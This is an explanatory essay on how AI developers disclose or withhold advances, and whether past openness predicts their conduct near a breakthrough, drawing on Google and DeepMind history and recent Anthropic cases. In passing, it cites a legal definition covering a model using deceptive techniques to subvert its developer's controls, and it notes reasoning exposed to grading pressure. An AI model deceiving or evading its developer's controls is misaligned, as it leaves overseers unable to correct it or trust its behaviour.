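# How technology companies disclose or conceal AI advances, and whether past openness predicts conduct near a breakthrough

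## What AI companies can disclose and what they can withhold

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish scientific papers, test results, safety reports and sometimes a model itself, free to download. They usually keep training data, engineering detail and unfinished products private. AI researchers have long held a strong norm of sharing. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cited a backlash among researchers against a closed-access journal and the growing number of conferences that ask authors for code and data. At the time, however, few researchers or laboratories released the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons.

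The gap between what insiders and outsiders know matters most when a company has trained a model far better than anything the public can use. Who learns of such a model, what they learn, and when were pressing questions in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. (A developer may use an unreleased model internally.) According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician had used such a model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but they cannot run the model behind it or learn anything from the proof about how Anthropic trained that model.

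### Five kinds of disclosure

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for a case like this. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, makes the point that openness has no single axis, and separates technical information (papers, data, source code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, split it further, into source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Goals and forecasts can be left aside here, since a company can announce an aim years before it has anything to show. That leaves five things a company can disclose about its actual work:

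- that a result or a model exists;
- how the company got there. *Method disclosure* means telling outsiders how a company built a system, well enough for experts to reuse the idea;
- the thing itself, meaning the weights, the code or the data. *Weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it;
- what the system can do. *Capability disclosure* means telling outsiders this, whether or not they learn how the company built it;
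- what went wrong, or might: risks and incidents.

A company can disclose any one of these while withholding most of the others. The existence of a model is the easiest to disclose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed an internal "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and data generation, and said it had no plans to release it. A company can also confirm that a model exists well before publishing any measurements. When a misconfigured website exposed draft posts about Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026, the company confirmed to the press that it was testing a "step change", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic published the table of scores in April. Companies sometimes release a product before the public knows its risks.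 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticised the delay because for those weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities at all.

A company can also disclose a model's capabilities and risks while withholding how it was built. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 covered the model's capabilities and safety but left out its architecture, hardware, amount of computation and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) is GPT-4's entry in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic score of what developers disclose. The graders gave the model zero for data size and quoted OpenAI's sentence about the omissions as the justification. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes training data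 as still particularly opaque and notes that many companies do not share even a model's size and architecture.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, but its developer can still keep the data and the training recipe secret. A developer can also explain an idea fully in a paper and withhold the code. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore treats weights, training data and training code as separate components. It also notes that a component can be available to everyone but accessible to few, because using it takes computing resources and skill. Developers can also let people use a model without letting them download it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API), downloadable and fully open.

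Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company disclosing a model's capabilities while withholding access to it. Anthropic published a full table of results, in which the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. OpenAI had done roughly the opposite with GPT-4.1, selling access without publishing the usual safety document. Even an extensive table is selective, though. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for any of the Mythos cyber benchmarks, so readers could see how often the model found real flaws but not how often it raised false alarms.

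Disclosing one kind of information can reveal another. Any disclosure about an advance reveals that it exists. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone measure its capability, so the developer can't hide for long what it does. An account of accidents may also reveal method. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi picked out errors from Anthropic's August 2026 report, including several about training, such as exposing the model's written reasoning to pressure from grading. Anthropic might never have volunteered those details in a paper on technique.

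### Papers, system cards, patents and secrets

Companies describe their methods mainly in research papers, which other experts usually review before a journal or conference accepts them. A technical report looks similar, but the company publishes it itself and decides what goes in, so a long report on GPT-4 could omit nearly everything about how the model was built. A *system card*, or model card, is a developer's document on a model's tests, limits and risks. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report, a separate document that covers catastrophic risk across the company's systems, that it publishes a system card each time it releases a model. A model that the company never releases may therefore never get one.

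Patents and trade secrets are the two classic legal protections for an invention. A patent holder publishes a description of the invention in return for an exclusive right to it for a limited period, so outsiders may read about the method but not freely use it. A *trade secret* is information that the law protects because its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes steps to keep it secret. One idea can't have both protections for long, since the published patent ends the secrecy, but a company can patent one part of a system and keep another secret.

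An *embargo* is a milder restriction that delays publication of a finished paper for a fixed period. Outsiders eventually learn the method, but the company gets a head start.

### Audience and timing

Whittlestone and Ovadya divided the decision about release into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). The five kinds above all concern content. The public is only one possible audience, and a company can tell a regulator, an outside evaluator or a paying customer things that it tells nobody else.

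Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies that sign keep a file on each general-purpose model. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* sets how precisely they report the same fact to different readers, including the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models.

| Fact about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
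|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description |

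Companies that build on the model automatically receive the information in their column. The AI Office and the national authorities must request theirs, stating a legal basis and a purpose. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the file, so an exact parameter count may stay in a company's records for years without anyone outside reading it.

Some customers can also learn about a model before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. There is a decent argument for telling some people about security flaws first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends notifying those who can repair a vulnerability before disclosing it more widely. That argument covers the details of a flaw,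 but it doesn't obviously extend to the existence or general strength of a model.

Outside evaluators may see a company's internal material under confidentiality terms and then publish a judgement, which gives the public evidence besides the company's word. METR, for example, is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated R&D, partly because that conclusion relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence.

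Regulators are the outsiders most likely to hear about a model that a company uses only internally. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when they deploy a model. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger this requirement. For such use, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

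In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how internal models score on a few public benchmarks, how long the models work without human steering, and who has access to them. Developers would report at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The researchers concede that publishing some of this information could do harm. For example, news that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research might push rivals to do the same. They therefore suggest giving summaries to the public and details to regulators and trusted third parties, with a short delay before some facts are published.

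The *disclosure lag* is the time between an event or result inside a company and its publication. According to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate its models. About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through those platforms in that time. Anthropic found the fault in April 2026 and disclosed it publicly on 14 August, about fifteen months after it began and four months after the discovery. Most of the lag passed before Anthropic noticed the fault, and a policy of openness cannot shorten that part. Anthropic spent some of the remaining four months searching the old conversations, and found no clearly malicious use.

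California's deadline is much shorter, at 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the report goes to officials, and the legal definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It includes death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, and some cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. A filter that failed for eleven months without known harm would probably fall outside it.

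Some refusals to release a model also turn out to be temporary, so a company classed as withholding may need to be reclassified within months. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by 28 May the company was planning to offer models of comparable cyber ability to all customers within weeks, after making what it called "swift progress" on safeguards.

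### Openness records and breakthroughs

An *openness record* is what a company has disclosed about its AI work in the past, sorted by kind of disclosure. A single grade would hide the difference between a company that published twenty papers on method and no incident reports and one that did the reverse. It also matters whether the company chose to disclose. The first news of Mythos came from a leak, so it doesn't count in Anthropic's favour, and a report required by statute is weaker evidence of a company's inclinations than a voluntary one.

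Any record of a company's disclosures is incomplete, because outsiders can't count what the company withheld. Anthropic's August 2026 report offers rare evidence of such an omission. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, had it assess the report's honesty, and published the result. According to the assessment, the report was mostly candid but left out the most informative incident. iXBT reported that Anthropic called the criticism fair.

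A *breakthrough* is an advance large enough that rivals or governments would change their plans if they knew of it. An advance can qualify even if nobody outside the company has heard of it. Mythos Preview probably qualifies, since the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about its capabilities after Anthropic announced it.

It is much harder to tell how big an advance Model 2 is. It was 1.5 points ahead on one composite index, which Zvi translates into about a month of ordinary progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, which looks like a large jump. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Outsiders have little chance of knowing the size of an advance at the time if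 the model's own developers can't be sure of it.

A few years later, hindsight will make one of those readings seem obvious. If a company publishes an idea that its staff think is modest, and the idea later transforms the field, the company will seem to have given away a breakthrough, even though nobody there faced that choice. An advance that a company recognised and successfully hid will be missing from the history altogether. A fair test of conduct near a breakthrough has to be based on what the decision-makers believed at the time, and dated evidence of that is scarce.

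Company announcements are an imperfect substitute because a company can benefit from sounding alarmed. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to signal "most powerful", and whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of computing power. R&D World thought such a shortage had probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, along with the security concerns the company cited.

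## Why companies publish research, and when it pays to stop

Publishing a new method in a paper reveals it to competitors and, unlike a patent, gives the company no right to stop them from using it. Economists have nevertheless identified several ways companies can profit from publishing.

One reason companies publish research is to help with hiring. Scientists care about their standing among other scientists, and many want to keep open the option of returning to a university, so a firm that lets them publish should be able to recruit better people or pay them less. This is hard to measure because the most able scientists may get both high pay and freedom to publish. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern addressed this problem by collecting job offers made to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several offers before they accepted one. He found that the more scientific jobs came with lower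 pay, even when he left out the academic ones. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person, which holds ability constant.

Stern studied biologists, but publishing helps careers in AI too. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Firms seem to respond to researchers' wish to publish. Ahmed, in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used 200 million job posts and 1.1 million publications to show that recruiting leads firms to publish more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they are hiring.

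Publishing can also help a firm learn from others. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly to absorb knowledge produced elsewhere, and Rosenberg argued in 1990 that papers and conferences keep a firm connected to outside scientists. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found some support for this in *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), which reports that firms that publish cite more recent science in their patents than firms that don't.

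The remaining reasons are more directly commercial. Publishing an idea can stop a rival from patenting it, because patents cover only new inventions. A firm may also give away one thing to sell another. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, point out that many leading AI research groups belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A free method that needs a lot of computing power may bring those companies customers. Outsiders may also improve what a firm releases. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, studied or experimented with BERT models.

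### The retreat from corporate science, and why AI was different

These benefits were not enough to keep most large companies in science. Arora and colleagues studied publicly traded American firms from 1980 to 2007, measuring investment in research by the journal papers company scientists published. The number of papers fell across a range of industries, but not in biotechnology. Investors came to place less value on a firm's publications, and so did companies acquiring other firms. Patents increased and kept their value.

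Firms seem to have published less partly because they narrowed their range of business. A company with many products has a better chance of using whatever its researchers find. Moving from the firms that narrowed least to those that narrowed most was associated with a drop in publications equal to 87% of the sample average. Companies had also learned that inventing something did not guarantee a profit from it. Xerox's laboratory, for example, invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it.

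Companies apparently published fewer papers because they were doing less science. Arora and colleagues considered whether firms were instead hiding their research, and mostly rejected that explanation. A firm worried about secrets would hold back applied papers, which are closest to products, but the decline was sharpest in basic science and in high-impact journals. Secrecy also wouldn't explain why acquirers paid less for scientific ability. A falling number of papers therefore isn't by itself evidence of concealment.

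In AI, by contrast, large technology companies began publishing more. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study how publishing changed after 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and made deep learning suddenly popular. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how much companies would have published without that shock. The largest technology firms published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, a large increase for firms that averaged 23 papers per computer science conference.

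Scarce talent is probably a large part of the reason companies publish. Deep learning depended on know-how that few people had and nobody had fully written down, so firms competed hard for the people who had it. Large firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers' pay in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The academic threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers with that much bargaining power could insist on publishing.

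Companies also had data and computers that universities lacked. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports an argument by Hartmann and Henkel that firms took up basic AI research mainly because data was central to their business and gave them an advantage over universities. Companies with these assets presumably lost less by publishing, since a rival who read the paper still needed the data and computers.

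Still, joining a company did not generally make a researcher more open. Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to American employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, while their earnings rose 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. By 2019 industry employed 68% of AI researchers but produced only about a third of AI papers. The publishing boom came from a much smaller group of firms than these figures cover, since "industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including many that never had a research laboratory.

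### A model of when to publish

This example uses invented figures. A firm has an idea that gives it a lead worth *v* million dollars a month. If the firm stays silent, rivals find the idea independently at a constant rate of 1/6 a month, so the lead lasts six months on average. Publishing the idea immediately would therefore cost the firm an average of 6*v* million dollars.

Publishing also brings benefits worth $30 million. The firm gets $25 million of that even if a rival is first, because publishing still appeals to job candidates and gives its scientists something to discuss with outsiders. The other $5 million, from credit and blocking patents, depends on being first.

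Publishing at once brings the firm $30 million. If its lead is worth $1 million a month, publishing costs $6 million, so it is much better than permanent secrecy. At $10 million a month, publishing costs $60 million, and the firm stays silent. The two options break even at $5 million a month.

The firm could also publish later. Suppose it has the $10 million lead and commits today to publishing in *T* months. The chance that no rival will have found the idea by then is e^(−T/6). In that case publishing gives up a lead still worth 60 on average in return for 30, a net loss of 30. If a rival has found the idea, the lead has already gone, so publishing costs nothing and brings 25. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives the advantage of publishing after *T* months over never publishing:

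25 × (1 − e^(−T/6)) − 30 × e^(−T/6) = 25 − 55e^(−T/6)

This starts at −30 and turns positive at about 4.7 months. The next table adds the value of the lead while it lasts to the benefits of publishing.

| Policy | Expected total if the lead is worth $1 million a month | Expected total if the lead is worth $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Publish after 3 months | $30.4 million | $51.6 million |
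| Publish after 6 months | $30.6 million | $64.8 million |
| Publish after 12 months | $30.9 million | $77.6 million |
| Never publish | $6.0 million | $60.0 million |

The firm has the same managers, scientists and culture in both columns, and it gains the same benefits from publishing. It loses almost nothing by publishing immediately when its lead is worth little, but immediate publication becomes the worst policy in the table when the lead is worth ten times as much. A company can therefore publish freely for years while its leads are small, then stop when it has a large one, without having changed its character. Its earlier papers are evidence that it valued the benefits of publishing, but they don't show how large a lead it would give up for them.

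The 4.7-month delay is the shortest that beats permanent secrecy, and longer delays do better still because the model leaves out the losses from waiting. In reality, a paper loses value as the field moves on, and scientists get impatient. If the benefits of publishing shrink by $1 million for each month of waiting, the firm with the small lead should publish at once and the firm with the large lead should wait about 13 months. If they shrink by $2 million a month, the firm with the large lead does best never to publish. Impatience can therefore lead to more secrecy, because little of the benefit remains by the time publication is safe. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers is a real delay of this general kind.

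The calculation also depends on the firm not knowing whether a rival has found the idea. A firm that can tell should wait until a rival finds it before publishing. If the rate of discovery is constant, a lead that has already lasted a year is still expected to last another six months, so the firm with the $10 million lead gains nothing by publishing before a rival catches up. Such a firm might publish a lot of research, but only on ideas its competitors already had.

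Staff who leave would shorten the lead, because they take knowledge with them. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked AI workers moving among more than 16,000 American companies and found that firms benefit substantially from other firms' investments in AI. If departures double the rate at which rivals get the idea, the lead lasts three months on average and the break-even value rises from $5 million a month to $10 million. Some scientists may also leave because they can't publish, which is another reason to let them publish.

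A leak of the method has the same effect as a rival's discovery, so the risk of a leak makes secrecy less valuable. A leak that reveals only the advance's existence does less damage, but rivals will probably look harder for something they know is possible, which also shortens the lead.

Danger to the public is a reason not to publish. If publishing the idea would do $40 million of harm to other people, and the firm counts that harm as its own, even the firm with the small lead should keep quiet, since 30 is less than 6 plus 40. A firm that looks only at its own profits would publish anyway. The effect on the public can also be a reason to publish, for instance when the paper describes a safety technique that other developers need.

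It's hard to tell which of these considerations led a company not to publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that companies may withhold safety research because it would help people defeat the protections. But some of the same research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. They add that sometimes nobody wants to do the work of writing a paper. A company may sincerely cite danger as its reason for withholding research that it would also have withheld to protect its lead.

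### Fewer papers and less code

If leads in AI have become more valuable, companies should be publishing less, and there is some evidence that they are. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded work rose from under 2% of AI papers in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and that the share has since fallen by 14%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, found that the proportion of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some signs of a broad fall in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind.

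Rising commercial value probably doesn't fully explain the fall in companies' share of conference papers. That share also falls when universities publish more, and it appears to have started falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made the commercial stakes obvious. Large companies can now attract citations without publishing at top conferences, so they may benefit less from publishing there. Researchers will also write fewer papers when a company moves them from open-ended work to products, as happened in the older industries that Arora and colleagues studied.

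The evidence is clearer that published ideas reached competitors. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examined which innovations were adopted in each of the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Google's ideas, including the Transformer architecture, were the most widely used, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. Google's competitors built on its research, but adoption counts don't measure how much money that cost Google.

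A company that publishes a method but keeps the code private earns much of the credit while leaving rivals to do the engineering. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, of which 94 presented a new machine-learning model. For each of the 94, they recorded the share of authors from industry and whether the code was public, which it was for 69. They estimated how the odds of releasing code varied with that share, controlling for the year and the number of authors.

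The odds of code release for a paper written entirely by industry authors were about 22% of those for a wholly academic paper. Since 81% of the academic teams released their code, that implies a rate of roughly 49% for industry-only teams, a gap of 32 percentage points. This is consistent with companies having more reason to hold back, but the sample of 94 papers is small, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 points to more than 60. Code release also became more common over the period, and papers from 2020 and 2021 were significantly more likely to include it.

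*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that industry papers have recently improved relative to academic ones in how fully they document what others need to reproduce the work, reversing the trend from earlier in the decade. The improvement coincided with a fall in industry's share of papers. One explanation the paper offers is that the industry papers still appearing are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. Another is that companies release code and data once these no longer give them an edge. Either way, the average can improve because companies have stopped publishing sensitive papers. Judging a company by how many of its papers come with code would then make it look more open while it was withholding more of its important work.

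## Publishing methods: Google and DeepMind

Google has probably given its competitors more usable AI ideas than any other company has. When Cottier and colleagues counted the innovations that developers of large language models had adopted, Google ranked first. Many other well-known papers came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its own research group, Google Brain, in April 2023. But Google has also kept important work secret for years, sometimes while publishing heavily on related subjects.

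### Systems that Google used first and described later

In the early 2000s Google had to spread its data and calculations over thousands of cheap machines, some of which were always breaking down. In October 2003 its engineers described their storage system, the Google File System, which the company already used widely. In December 2004 Google's Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat described MapReduce, which handled the calculations. A programmer writes one function to process each piece of data and another to combine the results. MapReduce divides the work among the machines and reruns whatever a crashed machine leaves unfinished. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books (2025), found it astonishing that Google had published its answer to a problem so central to its business.

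Dean and Ghemawat wrote the first version of MapReduce in February 2003, so Google used it for about 22 months before outsiders could read how it worked. Google did not release the code, but engineers elsewhere, including at its rival Yahoo, used the two papers to build a free equivalent called Hadoop.

Google was slower to disclose its first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the project began with a 2013 projection that Google would have to double the capacity of its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. This would have been very expensive with ordinary processors. Google designed, built and deployed a specialised chip in 15 months, and ran it in its data centers from 2015.

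Google publicly disclosed its custom machine learning chip, the TPU, in May 2016. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) called the work a "stealthy project" that had begun several years earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said little beyond claiming that the chip did far more work per watt than anything on sale, according to *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (Data Center Knowledge, 2016). *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (Jouppi, 2017) announced the release of the full study in April 2017, when Google had been using the chip for about two years.

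Jouppi, Young and their co-authors described in detail the grid of 65,536 multipliers at the chip's center, the memory around it and the main instructions. They reported that the chip ran Google's own applications 15 to 30 times faster, on average, than Intel and Nvidia chips of the same period. They withheld the chip's exact area, disclosing only that it was at most half that of the Intel chip. Google was about to move on to the second generation, TPU v2, which it deployed and revealed a month later.

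Competitors had reacted long before the study appeared. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Intel spent billions of dollars buying two AI chip startups within four months of the May 2016 announcement. Investors put $1.5 billion into 45 such startups over 18 months, and Amazon and Alibaba began developing their own chips. The paper's authors all work at Google and may give the TPU too much credit. Intel could have had other reasons to buy the startups, but it did so when Google had disclosed little more than that the chip existed and worked well.

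The first TPU probably counts as a breakthrough, because rivals apparently changed their plans once they heard of it. Google kept it secret for about a year while its researchers published many papers on machine learning.

The longest known delay, about six years, concerns the SparseCore, a small unit in TPU v2 that handles the large lookup tables in recommendation models. Google uses these models in advertising, search ranking, YouTube and its app store. The SparseCore was in the chip from 2017, but Google first disclosed it in *TPU v4* (2023). In the meantime, Google engineers published a diagram of TPU v2 that left the unit out, and readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing. The connection with advertising is a plausible reason for the secrecy, since Google makes most of its money from advertising.

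### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in all five games of a match in London. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when the journal *Nature* published the company's paper on the algorithms.

DeepMind probably stayed silent for these three to four months mainly because leading journals ask authors not to publicise results before publication, and expert review takes time. Competition probably had little to do with it. By waiting, DeepMind was also able to announce the result and the method on the same day, so other researchers could start work on the ideas as soon as they heard of the win.

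DeepMind disclosed AlphaGo's algorithm in full before the program played Lee Sedol, but its parent company concealed the hardware used in the match until afterwards. The January *Nature* paper described a system that ran on conventional processors and graphics chips. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee, one of the world's best players, in Seoul, and two months later Pichai revealed that the TPU had been its "secret sauce" there. Anyone who had used the paper to work out what the program needed in March would have assumed the wrong chips.

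### What Google gave away in the Transformer paper

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google and the University of Toronto introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The best translation programs until then read a sentence one word at a time. Each step had to wait for the one before it, so adding processors did not help much. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with a method that compares all the words in a sentence at once.

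The model turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word in the sentence, which gives each of them a relevance score. It divides the scores by a constant, converts them into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Stacking the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence into the matrices Q, K and V gives a single formula:

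Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax converts scores into weights, and *d* is the length of each key. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64, so the model divides each score by 8. They did this because long keys produce large scores, and they suspected that large scores almost stopped the model from learning through softmax.

They published nearly everything else that an expert would need:

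- the design: six layers in each half of the model, eight of these attention calculations side by side in each, and the width of every layer;
- the data, which were standard public collections of 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs;
- the hardware, a single machine with eight Nvidia graphics chips;
- the training run: 100,000 steps of 0.4 seconds, or about 12 hours, for the basic model and 3.5 days for the larger one;
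- the settings of the training algorithm, including the formula for how fast the model should learn at each step.

"Attention Is All You Need", Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer, listed the training data, hardware and training time. A competitor could buy the same machine, download the same translated sentences and have a working copy of the paper's larger model within days. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out nearly all the equivalent details.

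OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google published in a 2017 paper. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, traces their development from that paper to GPT-4.5 and says ChatGPT's launch led Google to declare a "code red" and reorganise. Google also benefited from the Transformer, and in 2019 it put BERT, its own Transformer-based model, into its search engine. OpenAI added a great deal of its own work, so the paper alone doesn't explain how Google fell behind.

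Google's researchers published the Transformer before the company depended on it. According to the 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues, Transformers made up 21% of the work on Google's TPUs by early 2019, about 15 months after the paper's conference publication, and 74% in 2026. In June 2017 the researchers had record scores on two translation tests and good results on one other language task. They thought the method would generalise, but their decision to publish it then is weak evidence of what Google would do with an idea it knew to be worth billions.

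| Advance | First use or result | Method published | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapReduce | February 2003 | December 2004 | 22 months |
| First TPU | 2015 | April 2017 | About 2 years |
| AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui | October 2015 | January 2016 | 3 to 4 months |
| Transformer | Not yet in wide use | June 2017 | None |
| SparseCore | 2017 | April 2023 | About 6 years |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | April 2023 | About 2 years |

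In these famous examples, which are not a random sample, Google waited longest to describe the systems its business already relied on. DeepMind and Google quickly published AlphaGo and the Transformer, respectively, which were research results without a product.

### The rules of 2023 and 2025

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, co-author of the MapReduce paper and by then Google's head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces the opening of the Washington Post story that revealed the instruction. According to the Post, Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* cites the Post's report, based on people familiar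 with the meeting, that researchers could release a paper only after Google had had the chance to build its findings into products. One motive was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

Google had long put its infrastructure into use before publishing papers about it, and the new rule extended this practice to AI research. The MapReduce paper and the first TPU study would have complied, since Google was already using those systems, but the Transformer paper would have had to wait. The rule as reported set no time limit, so the delay would depend on how quickly a product team took up the idea. Google could presumably still publish work with no commercial use immediately.

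In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had further restricted publication. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo if managers considered them "strategic". One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

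ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind acknowledged a new policy but maintained that it still shared a lot of research. That acknowledgment supports the anonymous former employees' account of the change, even though they may hold a grudge and some left because of the restrictions. ITdaily traces the shift to the 2023 merger, after which teams working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, had more access to resources than research teams did.

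Google took two years to publish on the first TPU, so a six-month delay is not long by its standards. Such a delay can also suit a company better than publishing immediately or keeping the work secret permanently. But Google was now delaying the kind of idea its researchers used to publish immediately.

The papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked are more troubling than the ones it delayed, which are eventually published. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a claim that the company held back research in which Google's models performed worse than others, along with research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, DeepMind held back the research on OpenAI's models to avoid appearing hostile. Both kinds of paper disclose capabilities and risks, not how to build Gemini, and withholding them protects a company's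 reputation and its relations with competitors. If the claim is right, DeepMind's published comparisons make Gemini look better than its own researchers found it to be.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that projects as important as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would hardly be released as readily under the new rules. This may be too pessimistic, because the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI, and a paper on proteins would do little to help OpenAI build a better chatbot.

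### Does a count of papers measure openness?

In response to the Financial Times, DeepMind said that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary of the newspaper's report on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. DeepMind also argued that the new process helps researchers find out early which work they can publish, so they waste less effort.

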